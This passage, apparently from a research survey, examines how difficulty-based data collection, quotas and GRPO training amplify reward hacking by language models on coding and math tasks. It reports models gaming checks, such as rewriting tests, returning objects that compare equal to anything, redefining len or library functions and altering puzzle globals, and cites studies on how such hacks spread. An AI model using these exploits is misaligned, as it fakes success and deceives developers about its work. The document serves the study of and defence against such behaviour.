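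- *Uniform* samples each problem until it has 40 correct answers.
- *Prop2Diff* first draws a batch of samples on each problem and calculates the fraction that fail. It then sets a quota in proportion to that fraction, up to 192 correct answers for the hardest problems, and samples until each problem meets its quota. Even the easiest problems keep at least one answer.

Under both rules, sampling for a problem stops after a maximum number of attempts, and the dataset keeps the correct answers found by then. With a maximum of 2,048 attempts, over 90% of problems reached the Uniform quota, which took about 5 million samples. Prop2Diff needed a maximum of at least 8,000 attempts and more than 15 million samples for the same share of problems to reach its quota. The team drew about 150 million samples in total to build two datasets of roughly 590,000 examples each.

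A problem needs a pass rate of about 2% to yield 40 passing answers in 2,048 attempts, so the model could pass the tests at least occasionally on most of the problems.

Tong and colleagues judged only the final answer, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Their quotas therefore count lucky guesses as successes. Rao and colleagues found that such false passes become more common on problems that take more attempts, which are the ones quotas favor. Deliberate exploits were less of a concern because the model wrote its solutions as plain text and could not run code or tamper with the check. But Tong and colleagues also suggest using their method for code generation, where models can run code and tamper with the check.

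### How quotas set the hack share

The hack share of a whole dataset is an average of the hack shares on the individual problems, weighted by how many accepted samples each problem supplies:

dataset hack share = sum of (accepted samples × H) / sum of accepted samples

The dataset's hack share is a weighted average of H across problems, and the collection rule sets the weights. Under equal sampling, each problem contributes accepted samples in proportion to its pass rate, p, so easy problems, which have low H, get the most weight. Under equal quotas, every problem has the same weight, so the hack share is the plain average of H. Under failure-proportional quotas, the weight is proportional to 1 − p, so the hardest problems count the most.

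Suppose a dataset has three problems, each with an exploit rate of 0.5%.

| Honest solve rate (s) | Hack share on the problem (H) | Weight under equal sampling | Weight under equal quotas | Weight under failure-proportional quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 0.805 | 1 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 4.8% | 0.105 | 1 | 0.895 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.010 | 1 | 0.990 |
| **Hack share of the dataset** | – | **1.6%** | **18%** | **26%** |

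The model hacks equally often under all three rules. With a quota of 40 accepted samples per problem, the dataset has 120 samples. About 22 are hacks, and 20 of those come from the hardest problem. Filling the quota takes about 50 attempts on the easiest problem, 380 on the middle one and 4,000 on the hardest.

Most of the increase comes from introducing quotas at all. Failure-proportional quotas add less because failure rates hardly distinguish a hard problem from an extremely hard one. Attempts fail 89.5% of the time on the middle problem and 99% on the hardest, so the two problems get nearly equal weights, although their hack shares differ by a factor of ten. Failure-proportional quotas mainly take weight away from the easy problem, and removing that problem entirely would raise the overall hack share only slightly further, to about 29%.

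A limit on attempts reduces the hack share. With at most 2,048 attempts per problem, the hardest problem supplies about 20 accepted samples instead of 40, and the dataset's hack share under equal quotas falls from 18% to 12%. Tong and colleagues introduced their limit to save computation, but it would also offer some protection against exploits. Without a limit, even a broken problem eventually fills its quota entirely with hacks, which takes about 8,000 attempts at an exploit rate of 0.5%.

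All of this depends on H rising with difficulty. If exploits take skill and h falls in proportion to s, then H is the same on every problem, and reweighting the problems doesn't change the dataset's hack share.

The best evidence of a flat relationship comes from false passes on software tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from real software issues. They sampled eight patches per task from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and looked for wrong patches among those that passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke behavior shared by the original code and the reference fix.

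By this strict rule, 26% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. The wrong share stayed between 19% and 36% whether a task had one pass in eight or eight in eight, while the formula with a constant false-pass rate would predict a much higher share on tasks that the model rarely passed. If the observed pattern holds generally, shifting the quota towards hard tasks would add few wrong patches of this kind.

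These false passes were probably mostly honest mistakes. The agents could not see the tests, and a typical wrong patch fixed the reported case but broke something nearby. Such a patch has to be almost right, so it should become rarer on harder tasks, as correct patches do. Exploits may not follow that pattern. The flat result may also hide a trend, because in another 37% of cases the two judges did not agree that the patch was correct, but no script proved it wrong. The researchers had also already removed tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. Correct patches rarely pass on those tasks, so wrong ones could make up a larger share of passes.

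### Rounds, cutoffs and medium difficulty

Later methods target hard problems in other ways. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled mathematics problems in rounds. Each problem got two attempts, those with no correct answer got ten more, and those still unsolved got another 100. On the three problems in the table above, this schedule gives an expected hack share of about 10%, between the shares for equal sampling and equal quotas. Nearly all the accepted samples on the hardest problem come from the last round.

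Liu and colleagues then kept answers of medium length, to avoid incomplete or repetitive reasoning. In programming, a similar rule might remove some hacks, since a program that returns stored answers can be very short.

Many developers instead set cutoffs and drop problems outside them. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes fine-tuning coding agents only on data from issues with both successes and failures in 3–12 attempts. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, describes two rounds of filtering, each using 16 attempts per problem to remove unsolved and easy problems. In *P1-VL* (2026), a project on physics olympiad problems, the researchers made 72 attempts at each problem and removed problems with a pass rate above 70%.

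An upper cutoff raises the hack share even without quotas, because it discards the problems where honest solutions are most common. Removing the 80% problem from the example increases the share under equal sampling from 1.6% to 8.7%. The number of hacks on the other two problems stays the same, but far fewer honest solutions remain.

*HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu et al., 2025) argues for training on problems of medium difficulty rather than the hardest or easiest ones. The researchers used 100 samples per problem to sort mathematics problems into three groups: those Qwen2.5-3B solved less than 12.5% of the time, those it solved more than 87.5% of the time, and those in between. Training on the middle group alone worked slightly better than training on everything, while training on either of the other groups alone was clearly worse.

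Drawing a hundred samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so the researchers developed a method that uses eight on average. It first draws three samples per problem, and a second model scores the reasoning in each. A problem counts as too hard if all three answers are wrong and the reasoning scores poorly, or as too easy if all three are right and the reasoning scores well. The remaining samples go to the other problems.

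After three rounds of training, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks depended on which problems had received the extra samples.

| Problems given the extra samples | Average score |
|---|---|
| Medium only | 47.5% |
| Medium and hardest | 46.0% |
| None (equal sampling) | 45.7% |
| Easiest only | 44.2% |
| Hardest only | 42.2% |

This seems to contradict *DART-Math*, but the sampling budgets were very different. Tong and colleagues drew enough samples to find dozens of correct answers to most of the hard problems. With a budget of eight samples per problem, extra attempts at the hardest problems often produce no correct answers, and the other problems are left with only three samples each. Xiong and colleagues also trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, while Tong and colleagues trained only on correct ones.

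A minimum pass rate should also limit hacking. Since H = h / p, if the exploit rate is 0.5% and the pass rate is at least 12.5%, at most 4% of the passing samples on any problem are hacks. But this limit holds only while exploits are rare, since a problem can also reach a medium pass rate because the model hacks it often.

### How hacks distort a difficulty filter

Filters for "hard but solvable" problems usually treat a single pass as proof that a solution exists. With a broken problem, any pass is a false one. If the exploit rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one pass in 64 attempts is:

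1 − 0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 27%

The problem then enters the dataset labelled as hard but solvable, with only hacks as its solutions.

More attempts make the filter worse at removing broken problems. Suppose half the candidate problems are broken, with h = 0.5% and s = 0, and the other half are sound but very hard, with h = s = 0.5%.

| Attempts per problem | Broken problems admitted | Sound problems admitted | Broken share of admitted problems |
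|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8% | 15% | 34% |
| 64 | 27% | 47% | 37% |
| 250 | 71% | 92% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99% | 50% |

With 1,000 attempts, the filter admits almost every problem, and half of the admitted problems are broken, as in the original pool. A developer who keeps one passing solution from each problem admitted after 64 attempts would have a dataset that is 68% hacks.

Frequent hacks cause the opposite error. A problem with s = 1% and h = 60% has a pass rate of 61%, so it looks moderately easy, although 98% of its passing samples are hacks. A method that favors medium difficulty would choose this problem, and a failure-proportional rule would give it a smaller quota and fill it almost entirely with hacks. If h were 75%, a filter with a 70% upper cutoff would discard the problem as too easy. That would keep the hacks out, but it would also remove a problem that the model rarely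 solves honestly.

Exploit rates this high do occur on some impossible tasks. On ImpossibleBench's one-off software issues, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48% of the time and GPT-5 passed 76%, rates that would make many of those issues look medium or easy. Those agents could read and edit the tests, so the rates would be lower in a more restricted setting.

The choice of model for measuring difficulty also affects which problems are kept. *Magistral* describes using a stronger model, already trained by reinforcement learning, for the second round of filtering, so that hard problems would not be thrown out by mistake. A stronger model should solve more sound problems, but if it has also learned to exploit the check, it will pass the check on more broken ones too. If it exploits the check in 5% of its attempts at a broken problem, 16 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one pass, which is enough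 to admit the problem.

Small samples also make difficulty labels unreliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 MATH problems and labelled a problem as hard if its pass rate was 10% or less. With 8–16 samples per problem, only 63–73% of the problems labelled hard in at least one of two separate labellings were labelled hard in both. They estimate that reaching 90% would take 242 samples per problem.

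A label of "never solved" can be wrong too. In the same experiments, 218 problems were labeled as ones on which the model had earned no reward in training. Chakma and colleagues drew 128 new samples for each problem and found at least one correct final answer on 116 of the problems. Collectors therefore have a good reason to retry problems that seem unsolvable, but retrying broken problems only gives the model more chances to hack.

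### How often hard problems are broken

Selecting problems for low pass rates makes broken ones more common in the resulting set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

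The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required particular implementation details. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for behavior that the issue did not specify.

Human experts had already screened this benchmark for such flaws, so unscreened training data is likely to be worse. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found flawed tests on 74% of the tasks their model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. They used two language models to examine each test condition and counted a flaw only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue.

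A task with this flaw can still be passed, because a patch may match the hidden requirement by luck. On one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight. On another, the tests required a second feature that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 samples, 30 did what the issue asked and failed, and the only one that passed had gone beyond the request. That solution isn't a hack, but it isn't a good example of following instructions either.

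A model can also pass a seemingly impossible task from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems rated almost impossible in the audit. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software. A model that has seen the answer can therefore solve a task that is broken for other models.

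A pass is still some evidence, though not proof, that a task is sound, at least when agents can't see the tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts and a larger budget on each task that had never been solved. Tests were flawed in 79% of the tasks that remained unsolved and 34% of those the model then solved at least once. If hacks had been the main source of these late passes, the gap would probably have been much smaller.

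Replacing a benchmark does not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI initially encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then ran a similar audit on it. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, OpenAI estimated from that audit that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### The ACES puzzles

One project searched for hard problems automatically and later found hacks among the solutions. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a method in which one language model invents Python puzzles and another tries to solve them. Each puzzle is a function `f` that checks an answer, and a solution is a function `g` that produces an answer for which `f` returns `True`.

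The solver attempts every new puzzle 50 times. If all 50 attempts fail, ACES discards the puzzle. Otherwise, the puzzle's difficulty score is 100 minus the solver's success rate in percent. A puzzle solved once in 50 attempts gets the highest possible score, 98. ACES then gives priority to high-scoring puzzles when choosing examples for generating new ones.

A broken puzzle that the solver hacks once in 50 attempts would also score 98. It would be more likely to serve as an example, and its flaw could spread to later puzzles. If the solver hacks a broken puzzle in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 22% chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts.

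Pourcel and colleagues considered a different loophole, in which the puzzle generator writes an `f` that returns `True` at random one time in 50, but they did not observe it. They also saw no solver tamper with Python in the original experiments, which used Llama-3-70B to measure difficulty.

This changed when the team ran ACES again with newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They pooled puzzles from many generators, removed near-duplicates and kept 250 of the hardest. A small fraction of these turned out to be unsolvable. One required a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Another required a threshold that at least 5,000,000 paths would meet, in a graph with only 1,024 paths.

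If ACES applied its usual rule, an unsolvable puzzle could have entered the collection only through a false pass. The team had not yet built a hack detector when it generated the puzzles, so hacks by the solver are a plausible explanation.

The team then tested about 80 open-weight models, with ten samples per puzzle, or 2,500 per model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did surprisingly well. When the team read its solutions, they found that many fooled the check instead of solving the puzzle. In one common exploit, `g` returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison in `f` succeeds. In another, `len` returns 3 for a one-character string. Some solutions replaced functions in Python's standard library before `f` called them. On the impossible graph puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 changed a global variable so that the graph had over 8 million paths, then solved the new puzzle correctly.

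To count these exploits, the team wrote a program that searches the code for them. It correctly classified all 70 hacks and 26 clean solutions in a hand-labelled set. But the team had refined the program on hand-labelled examples, so it may be less accurate on new code, especially for unfamiliar tricks.

More than 10% of gpt-oss-120b's apparent solutions were exploits, and excluding them removed most of its lead over older models. The best honest solve rates in the study were around 60%, so the puzzles were not extremely hard for the strongest models. If gpt-oss-120b honestly solved 60% of its samples and 10% of its passes were hacks, it would have used exploits in about 6.7% of all samples. At that rate, hacks would make up 87% of the passes on a puzzle it solved honestly 1% of the time.

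Most of the 80 models hardly hacked, and 10–15 produced nearly all of the exploits. Every reasoning model hacked 2 to 23 times as often as the comparable non-reasoning model from the same family. The largest gap was between Phi-4, with 5 hacks in 2,500 samples, and one of its reasoning versions, with 114.

No model combined a low honest solve rate with a high hacking rate. This supports the idea that hacking takes skill, since the exploits require a good knowledge of Python. It also means that the models with the highest exploit rates produced many honest solutions, at least on average, which lowered the share of their passing solutions that were hacks. However, some capable models hacked very little, so ability alone does not explain the differences in hacking rates.

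The setting makes hacking unusually easy. The model sees the whole check, and its code runs in the same process as the check, where it can change almost anything. The prompt also asked for code only, so the models had little room to report that a puzzle was impossible. The same models would probably hack less often against hidden tests, but the results show that a search for hard, solvable problems can collect unsolvable ones.

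### What hard problems add to training

Despite these risks, training on hard problems can help. *DART-Math* compares this approach with training on a dataset of the same size built by equal sampling. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Equal sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
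| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Both quota rules helped every model, and Prop2Diff, which favors hard problems most, did best. The gains were much smaller for the two stronger models. On GSM8K, however, where most problems are easy, Prop2Diff slightly lowered all four models' scores.

When Tong and colleagues added one accepted answer for each hard problem missing from the equal-sampling dataset, results on MATH barely improved. The benefit seems to require many solutions to each hard problem, so a developer who keeps very few samples from the hardest problems to avoid hacks would probably lose that benefit.

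Other projects also report gains from deliberately difficult data. *QueST* (2025) trains a model to generate difficult programming problems, and reports better results than earlier methods with less fine-tuning data, particularly on hard problems. The project summary page *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models (ACES)* reports that fine-tuning on ACES puzzles beat training on data from other generators, and that the advantage grew as the test problems became harder.

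Sampling in rounds gave more mixed results. When Liu and colleagues added the answers collected this way to their other training data, the score on MATH500 rose from 75.4% to 76.0%, but on the harder AIME24 competition problems it fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop may be noise.

These experiments did not measure how many accepted samples were hacks, so the gains are net of any harm the hacks did. The largest gains came from mathematics, where the model could not tamper with the check, so they may not carry over to code.

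Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the closest test for code. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on several sets of 512 tasks. One set came from the original SWE-Gym tasks, and another came from tasks that had passed their audit. The two sets had the same number of tasks that the model never solved and nearly the same average pass rate. For a third set, they replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks that the model sometimes solved, as a simple difficulty filter would.

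| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |

Auditing the tests helped on average, but removing the never-solved tasks did not. Each set had three training runs. The scores from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but every run on the audited tasks had a higher average gain than every run on the original tasks.

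The filter removed 40% of the tasks with flawed tests, but the model had almost never earned a reward on those, so they had little influence on training. The filter kept the flawed tasks that the model sometimes passed. It also removed the hard tasks with sound tests. In the audited set, the model began during training to solve some of the tasks with sound tests that it had never solved before, and it earned a reward on 7.6% of its attempts at such tasks. On never-solved tasks with flawed tests, the reward rate stayed at 0.8%.

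## What does the mix do to a model trained on it?

A model trained on passing samples learns from the hacks as well as the genuine solutions. If only a small share of the samples are hacks, the model may rarely hack after fine-tuning, but its hacking may then increase quickly during reinforcement learning with the same tests.

### Fine-tuning on a few hacks

In *Countdown-Code*, the model has to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and it can edit both. About 190 of the 15,599 passing solutions from o4-mini were hacks, or about 1.2%. In some of them, o4-mini failed to find a correct answer and then replaced the test with one that always passes.

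Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions and then trained them with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles. The models hacked close to 0% of the time when reinforcement learning began, but during this training the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next word, and on 85% under ordinary sampling.

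Neither model learned to hack when reinforcement learning started without the fine-tuning. The hacks in the fine-tuning data seem to have caused the hacking, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate also stayed near zero when the researchers removed them before fine-tuning. The model then solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition they tried.

The data also influenced which exploit the model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target instead. Asked to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it found an expression equal to 175 and reset the target to 175.

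Without fine-tuning, only two of the eight models began hacking during reinforcement learning. Even after fine-tuning on the data with hacks, Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

To test whether the smaller models had been trained on too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of exactly 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The table shows the approximate hack rates three models reached in later reinforcement learning.

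| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking took longest to rise sharply when 5% of the training solutions were hacks. The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the share of hacks matters more than their number. Its hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000.

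The result for Qwen2.5-3B is hard to interpret because the test did not include a training mix with 0% hacks. Without fine-tuning, the model hacked on about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning, so the 19% rate with fine-tuning is an improvement. The 1,900 honest solutions in its training data may have reduced hacking more than the 100 hacks increased it.

Honest mistakes in the training data can also harm a model, although they contain no exploit for it to copy. In a test by He and colleagues, training on a random mix of right and wrong solutions lowered a model's solve rate.

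### A low share from easy puzzles

The 1.2% share comes from puzzles that were easy for o4-mini. About 97% of its solutions passed, so hacks were rare among the passes for the same reason that they were rare among all samples. If o4-mini had hacked equally often on problems with an honest solve rate of 1%, the hack share would have been:

1.2 / (1.2 + 1) ≈ 55%

The share would be higher still if o4-mini hacked only after failing. If the total was exactly 16,000, the check rejected about 400 solutions and accepted about 190 hacks. The model therefore hacked in roughly a third of the cases where it had no honest solution. At that rate, hacks would make up about 97% of the passes on problems with a 1% solve rate. This estimate is rough because the total is rounded and some of the rejected solutions may have failed for other reasons, such as bad formatting.

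Both shares are far above 20%, the highest share that Khalifa and colleagues tested. A developer who sets quotas for hard problems could therefore end up with data that is much more contaminated than theirs, even with the same model and the same loophole.

### Hacking on other tasks

The trained models also hacked more on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and used a model judge to look for solutions that hard-coded the visible answers. They reported the hack share, which is the fraction of solutions that were hacks among those that passed the visible tests.

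On HumanEval, this share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B over the two stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned from the puzzles to rewrite a test, while the hacks on HumanEval mostly stored answers, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one trick.

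On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the shares after reinforcement learning were lower, at 10–14%. If the exploit rate were constant, they would have been higher. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder problems also made hacks harder to carry out. But the two sets differ in more than difficulty, and in some cases the judge's labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

### Training on data with the hacks removed

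Removing hacks from the data does not always work as well as it did for *Countdown-Code*. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test each. They told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one, and it did so in 28% of samples. They then collected 146 honest solutions, using a model judge and manual checks to exclude hacks, and trained the model on them with the instruction deleted from the prompt.

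After this training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained it on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it hacked less often.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Because the instruction had been deleted, the training taught the model to think about the tests without being asked. Training on the solutions alone would have tested this explanation most directly, but the researchers did not do this.

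GPT-4o also hacked more after training on this data, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. Developers do not normally tell a model to hack when they collect training data, and the researchers doubt that this effect explains why leading models hack. Still, the GPT-4o result shows that training on a dataset with no hacks can raise the exploit rate.

### How reinforcement learning weights a rare pass

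Reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch, so a hack that passes early makes later hacks more likely. In GRPO, which compares samples for the same problem, each one receives an *advantage* that determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and k of n samples pass. The advantage of a pass is then √((n − k) / k), and the advantage of a failure is −√(k / (n − k)). The next table gives the values for 16 samples.

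| Passing samples | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 12 | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | −3.9 |

When only one sample in a group passes, it gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each passing sample when half of them pass. If that one pass is a hack, training reinforces it strongly and reinforces nothing else in the group. On an easy problem where 12 samples pass honestly and one hacks, the hack's advantage is only 0.5, and each of the 12 honest solutions gets the same advantage.

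When no sample in a group passes, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Very hard problems therefore affect the model only through the rare groups where a sample passes. With a hack rate of h = 0.5% and an honest solve rate of s = 0.05%, about 8% of groups of 16 contain a pass, and 91% of those passes are hacks.

This weighting gives hard problems more influence than they have in an ordinary accepted set. In the earlier example of three problems with honest solve rates of 80%, 10% and 0.5%, hacks are 1.6% of the passing samples under equal sampling, but they receive about 5% of the total positive advantage with GRPO and groups of 16. That is less than the 18% they make up under equal quotas, because most groups on the hardest problem contain no passing sample.

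Some versions of GRPO subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. A lone pass among 16 attempts then gets an advantage of 0.94, and a pass in a group where half pass gets 0.5, so the relative boost for a rare pass is smaller than it is with the division.

### A full training run

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems. The training environment had the `run_tests()` loophole, which lets the model supply its own test function. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing, whether it passed honestly or through the loophole. Each training step used 16 samples for each of 16 problems.

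The model began with a solve rate of about 20%. In an earlier version of the experiment, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of samples before training. At that rate, a batch of 256 samples would contain a hack or an attempt about once every four steps, and hacks would make up less than 0.5% of passes.

At first, the model mostly improved at the task, and its solve rate had reached about 35% when hacking began to rise sharply. In the earlier version, this rise began after 80–100 steps. The model then started defining its own test function in nearly every answer, including correct ones. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests. In some runs, correct solutions became rarer late in training as plain hacks replaced them.

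Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems while keeping their number the same. The hard set was the one described above. The easy set was the 992 easiest problems from a larger pool, with an initial solve rate of 49%. They trained on each set ten times, for 400 steps per run, and counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions. All ten runs on the hard set met this criterion, compared with six of the ten on the easy set.

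With ten runs each, that gap could be due to chance. The difference in timing is clearer, since hacking began to rise sharply about 70 steps later on the easy set. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference, which suggests that easier problems did more than postpone the hacking.

Wong and colleagues think that frequent correct solutions limit hacking by giving the model another source of reward. The GRPO arithmetic supports this, because a hack gets little advantage when most samples in its group pass. But the easy set also has more problems that the model always solves, and groups where every sample passes have no effect on the model. Part of the delay could therefore come from slower learning in general.

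### Competition from the honest task

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) isolates this competition with an artificial exploit. The small model Llama-3.2-1B wrote short texts, and the reward included a hidden bonus for using a word that the prompt never mentioned. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and only the hidden word changed from run to run.

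| Hidden word | Share of texts with the word before training | Steps until half of the texts contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of texts by step 100 and still rising, so a low initial rate delayed this exploit but didn't prevent it. The rates for the rarest words are uncertain because they match just one, two and three appearances in 640 texts. The order of "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" could easily be due to chance.

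In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver", and the model had to follow explicit writing rules, such as using exactly five sentences. Prime Intellect changed how these rules counted toward the reward.

| Requirement for the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Follow only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
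| Follow any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack took over soonest when the visible task was too hard for the model. It took over somewhat sooner when the model had already solved the task than when the model could still improve. In the two faster cases, the visible reward hardly varied between samples, so most of the difference in reward came from the hidden word.

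Prime Intellect found a similar effect when it banned words containing the letter "v". The ban should have blocked the hack because it rules out "silver", but it made hacking easier. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible reward stopped improving early, and the model turned to the hidden bonus instead.

Each setting appears to have had only one run, and the two settings with room for improvement differ by 19 steps, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The setup also differs from a pass/fail check, because the model could earn the bonus without giving up on the task. But the result for the unreachable task agrees with the GRPO arithmetic for hard problems, where a rare hack is often the only sample with a high reward.

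### Problem order and samples per problem

The largest set of training runs comes from *SimHack*, in which Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs of two Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems, most of them with the `run_tests()` loophole. They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step where at least half of the samples were hacks. Their count of hacks differs from the exploit rate h because it includes failed attempts and some correct solutions.

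The initial hack rate did not determine how soon a model reached 50%. Some starting models with a higher initial rate took much longer than others with a lower one, and repeated runs of the same setup also varied. The initial rate may be a poor guide across models but still matter when everything else is equal, which would reconcile this finding with Prime Intellect's results for common and rare words. Prime Intellect kept the model and the task the same and changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting models.

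The order of the problems also mattered. Runs that started with the easiest problems reached the onset earlier than runs with many of the other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to be reinforced over a hack the model has already found. If they are right, the common practice of training on easy problems before hard ones makes hacks most likely to take hold near the end of training.

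Drawing more samples per problem also made hacking start earlier. A larger group is more likely to contain a hack for training to reinforce. At a hack rate of 0.1%, the chance is 6.2% with 64 samples and 1.6% with 16. However, going from 16 to 64 also quadrupled the total number of samples per step, so although hacking took over in fewer steps, it may not have needed fewer samples.

Deng and colleagues used their records to build a simulator that predicts the onset for a new setup. They designed several problem orders by hand, chose the four that looked most promising in the simulator, and trained real models with them. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before that point. The problems and the loophole were the same in each case, so a developer can nearly double the time before hacks dominate by changing only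 the order.

### Which exploits spread

Reinforcement learning can raise the overall hack share even if it never favors hacks over honest solutions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) start from an idealized form of training that makes all passing samples for a problem more likely by the same factor. This leaves the hack share on each problem unchanged. But training raises the pass rate most on hard problems, which have the highest hack shares, so those problems contribute a growing fraction of all passes.

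If training continues until every sample passes, each problem contributes equally. In the three-problem example, the overall hack share would rise from 1.6% to 18%, the same as under equal quotas.

Real training also changes the hack share on individual problems, because all problems share the same model weights. Li, Pandey and Chen studied this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. In some versions, the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for many or all of them.

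Before training, about 13% of the passes were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When a single wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. The contrast was stronger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 when one wrong answer worked on all of them.

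Each problem that rejects a wrong answer trains the model to avoid it, and this carries over to problems that accept it. If every problem accepts the answer, none of them trains the model to avoid it. When Li, Pandey and Chen trained a separate copy of the model on each problem, the number of problems that accepted the answer no longer mattered.

Exploits that tamper with the test, like those in *Countdown-Code*, work on almost any problem with the same kind of check, whereas an honest mistake that passes one weak test usually passes only that one. Training may therefore increase the share of deliberate exploits and reduce the share of accidental false passes, even if the two are equally common in the first batch. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this as a possible reason some studies find that training amplifies hacking and others do not, but they have not tested it on language models. In their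 experiments, the direction of the change also depended on the size of the training steps.

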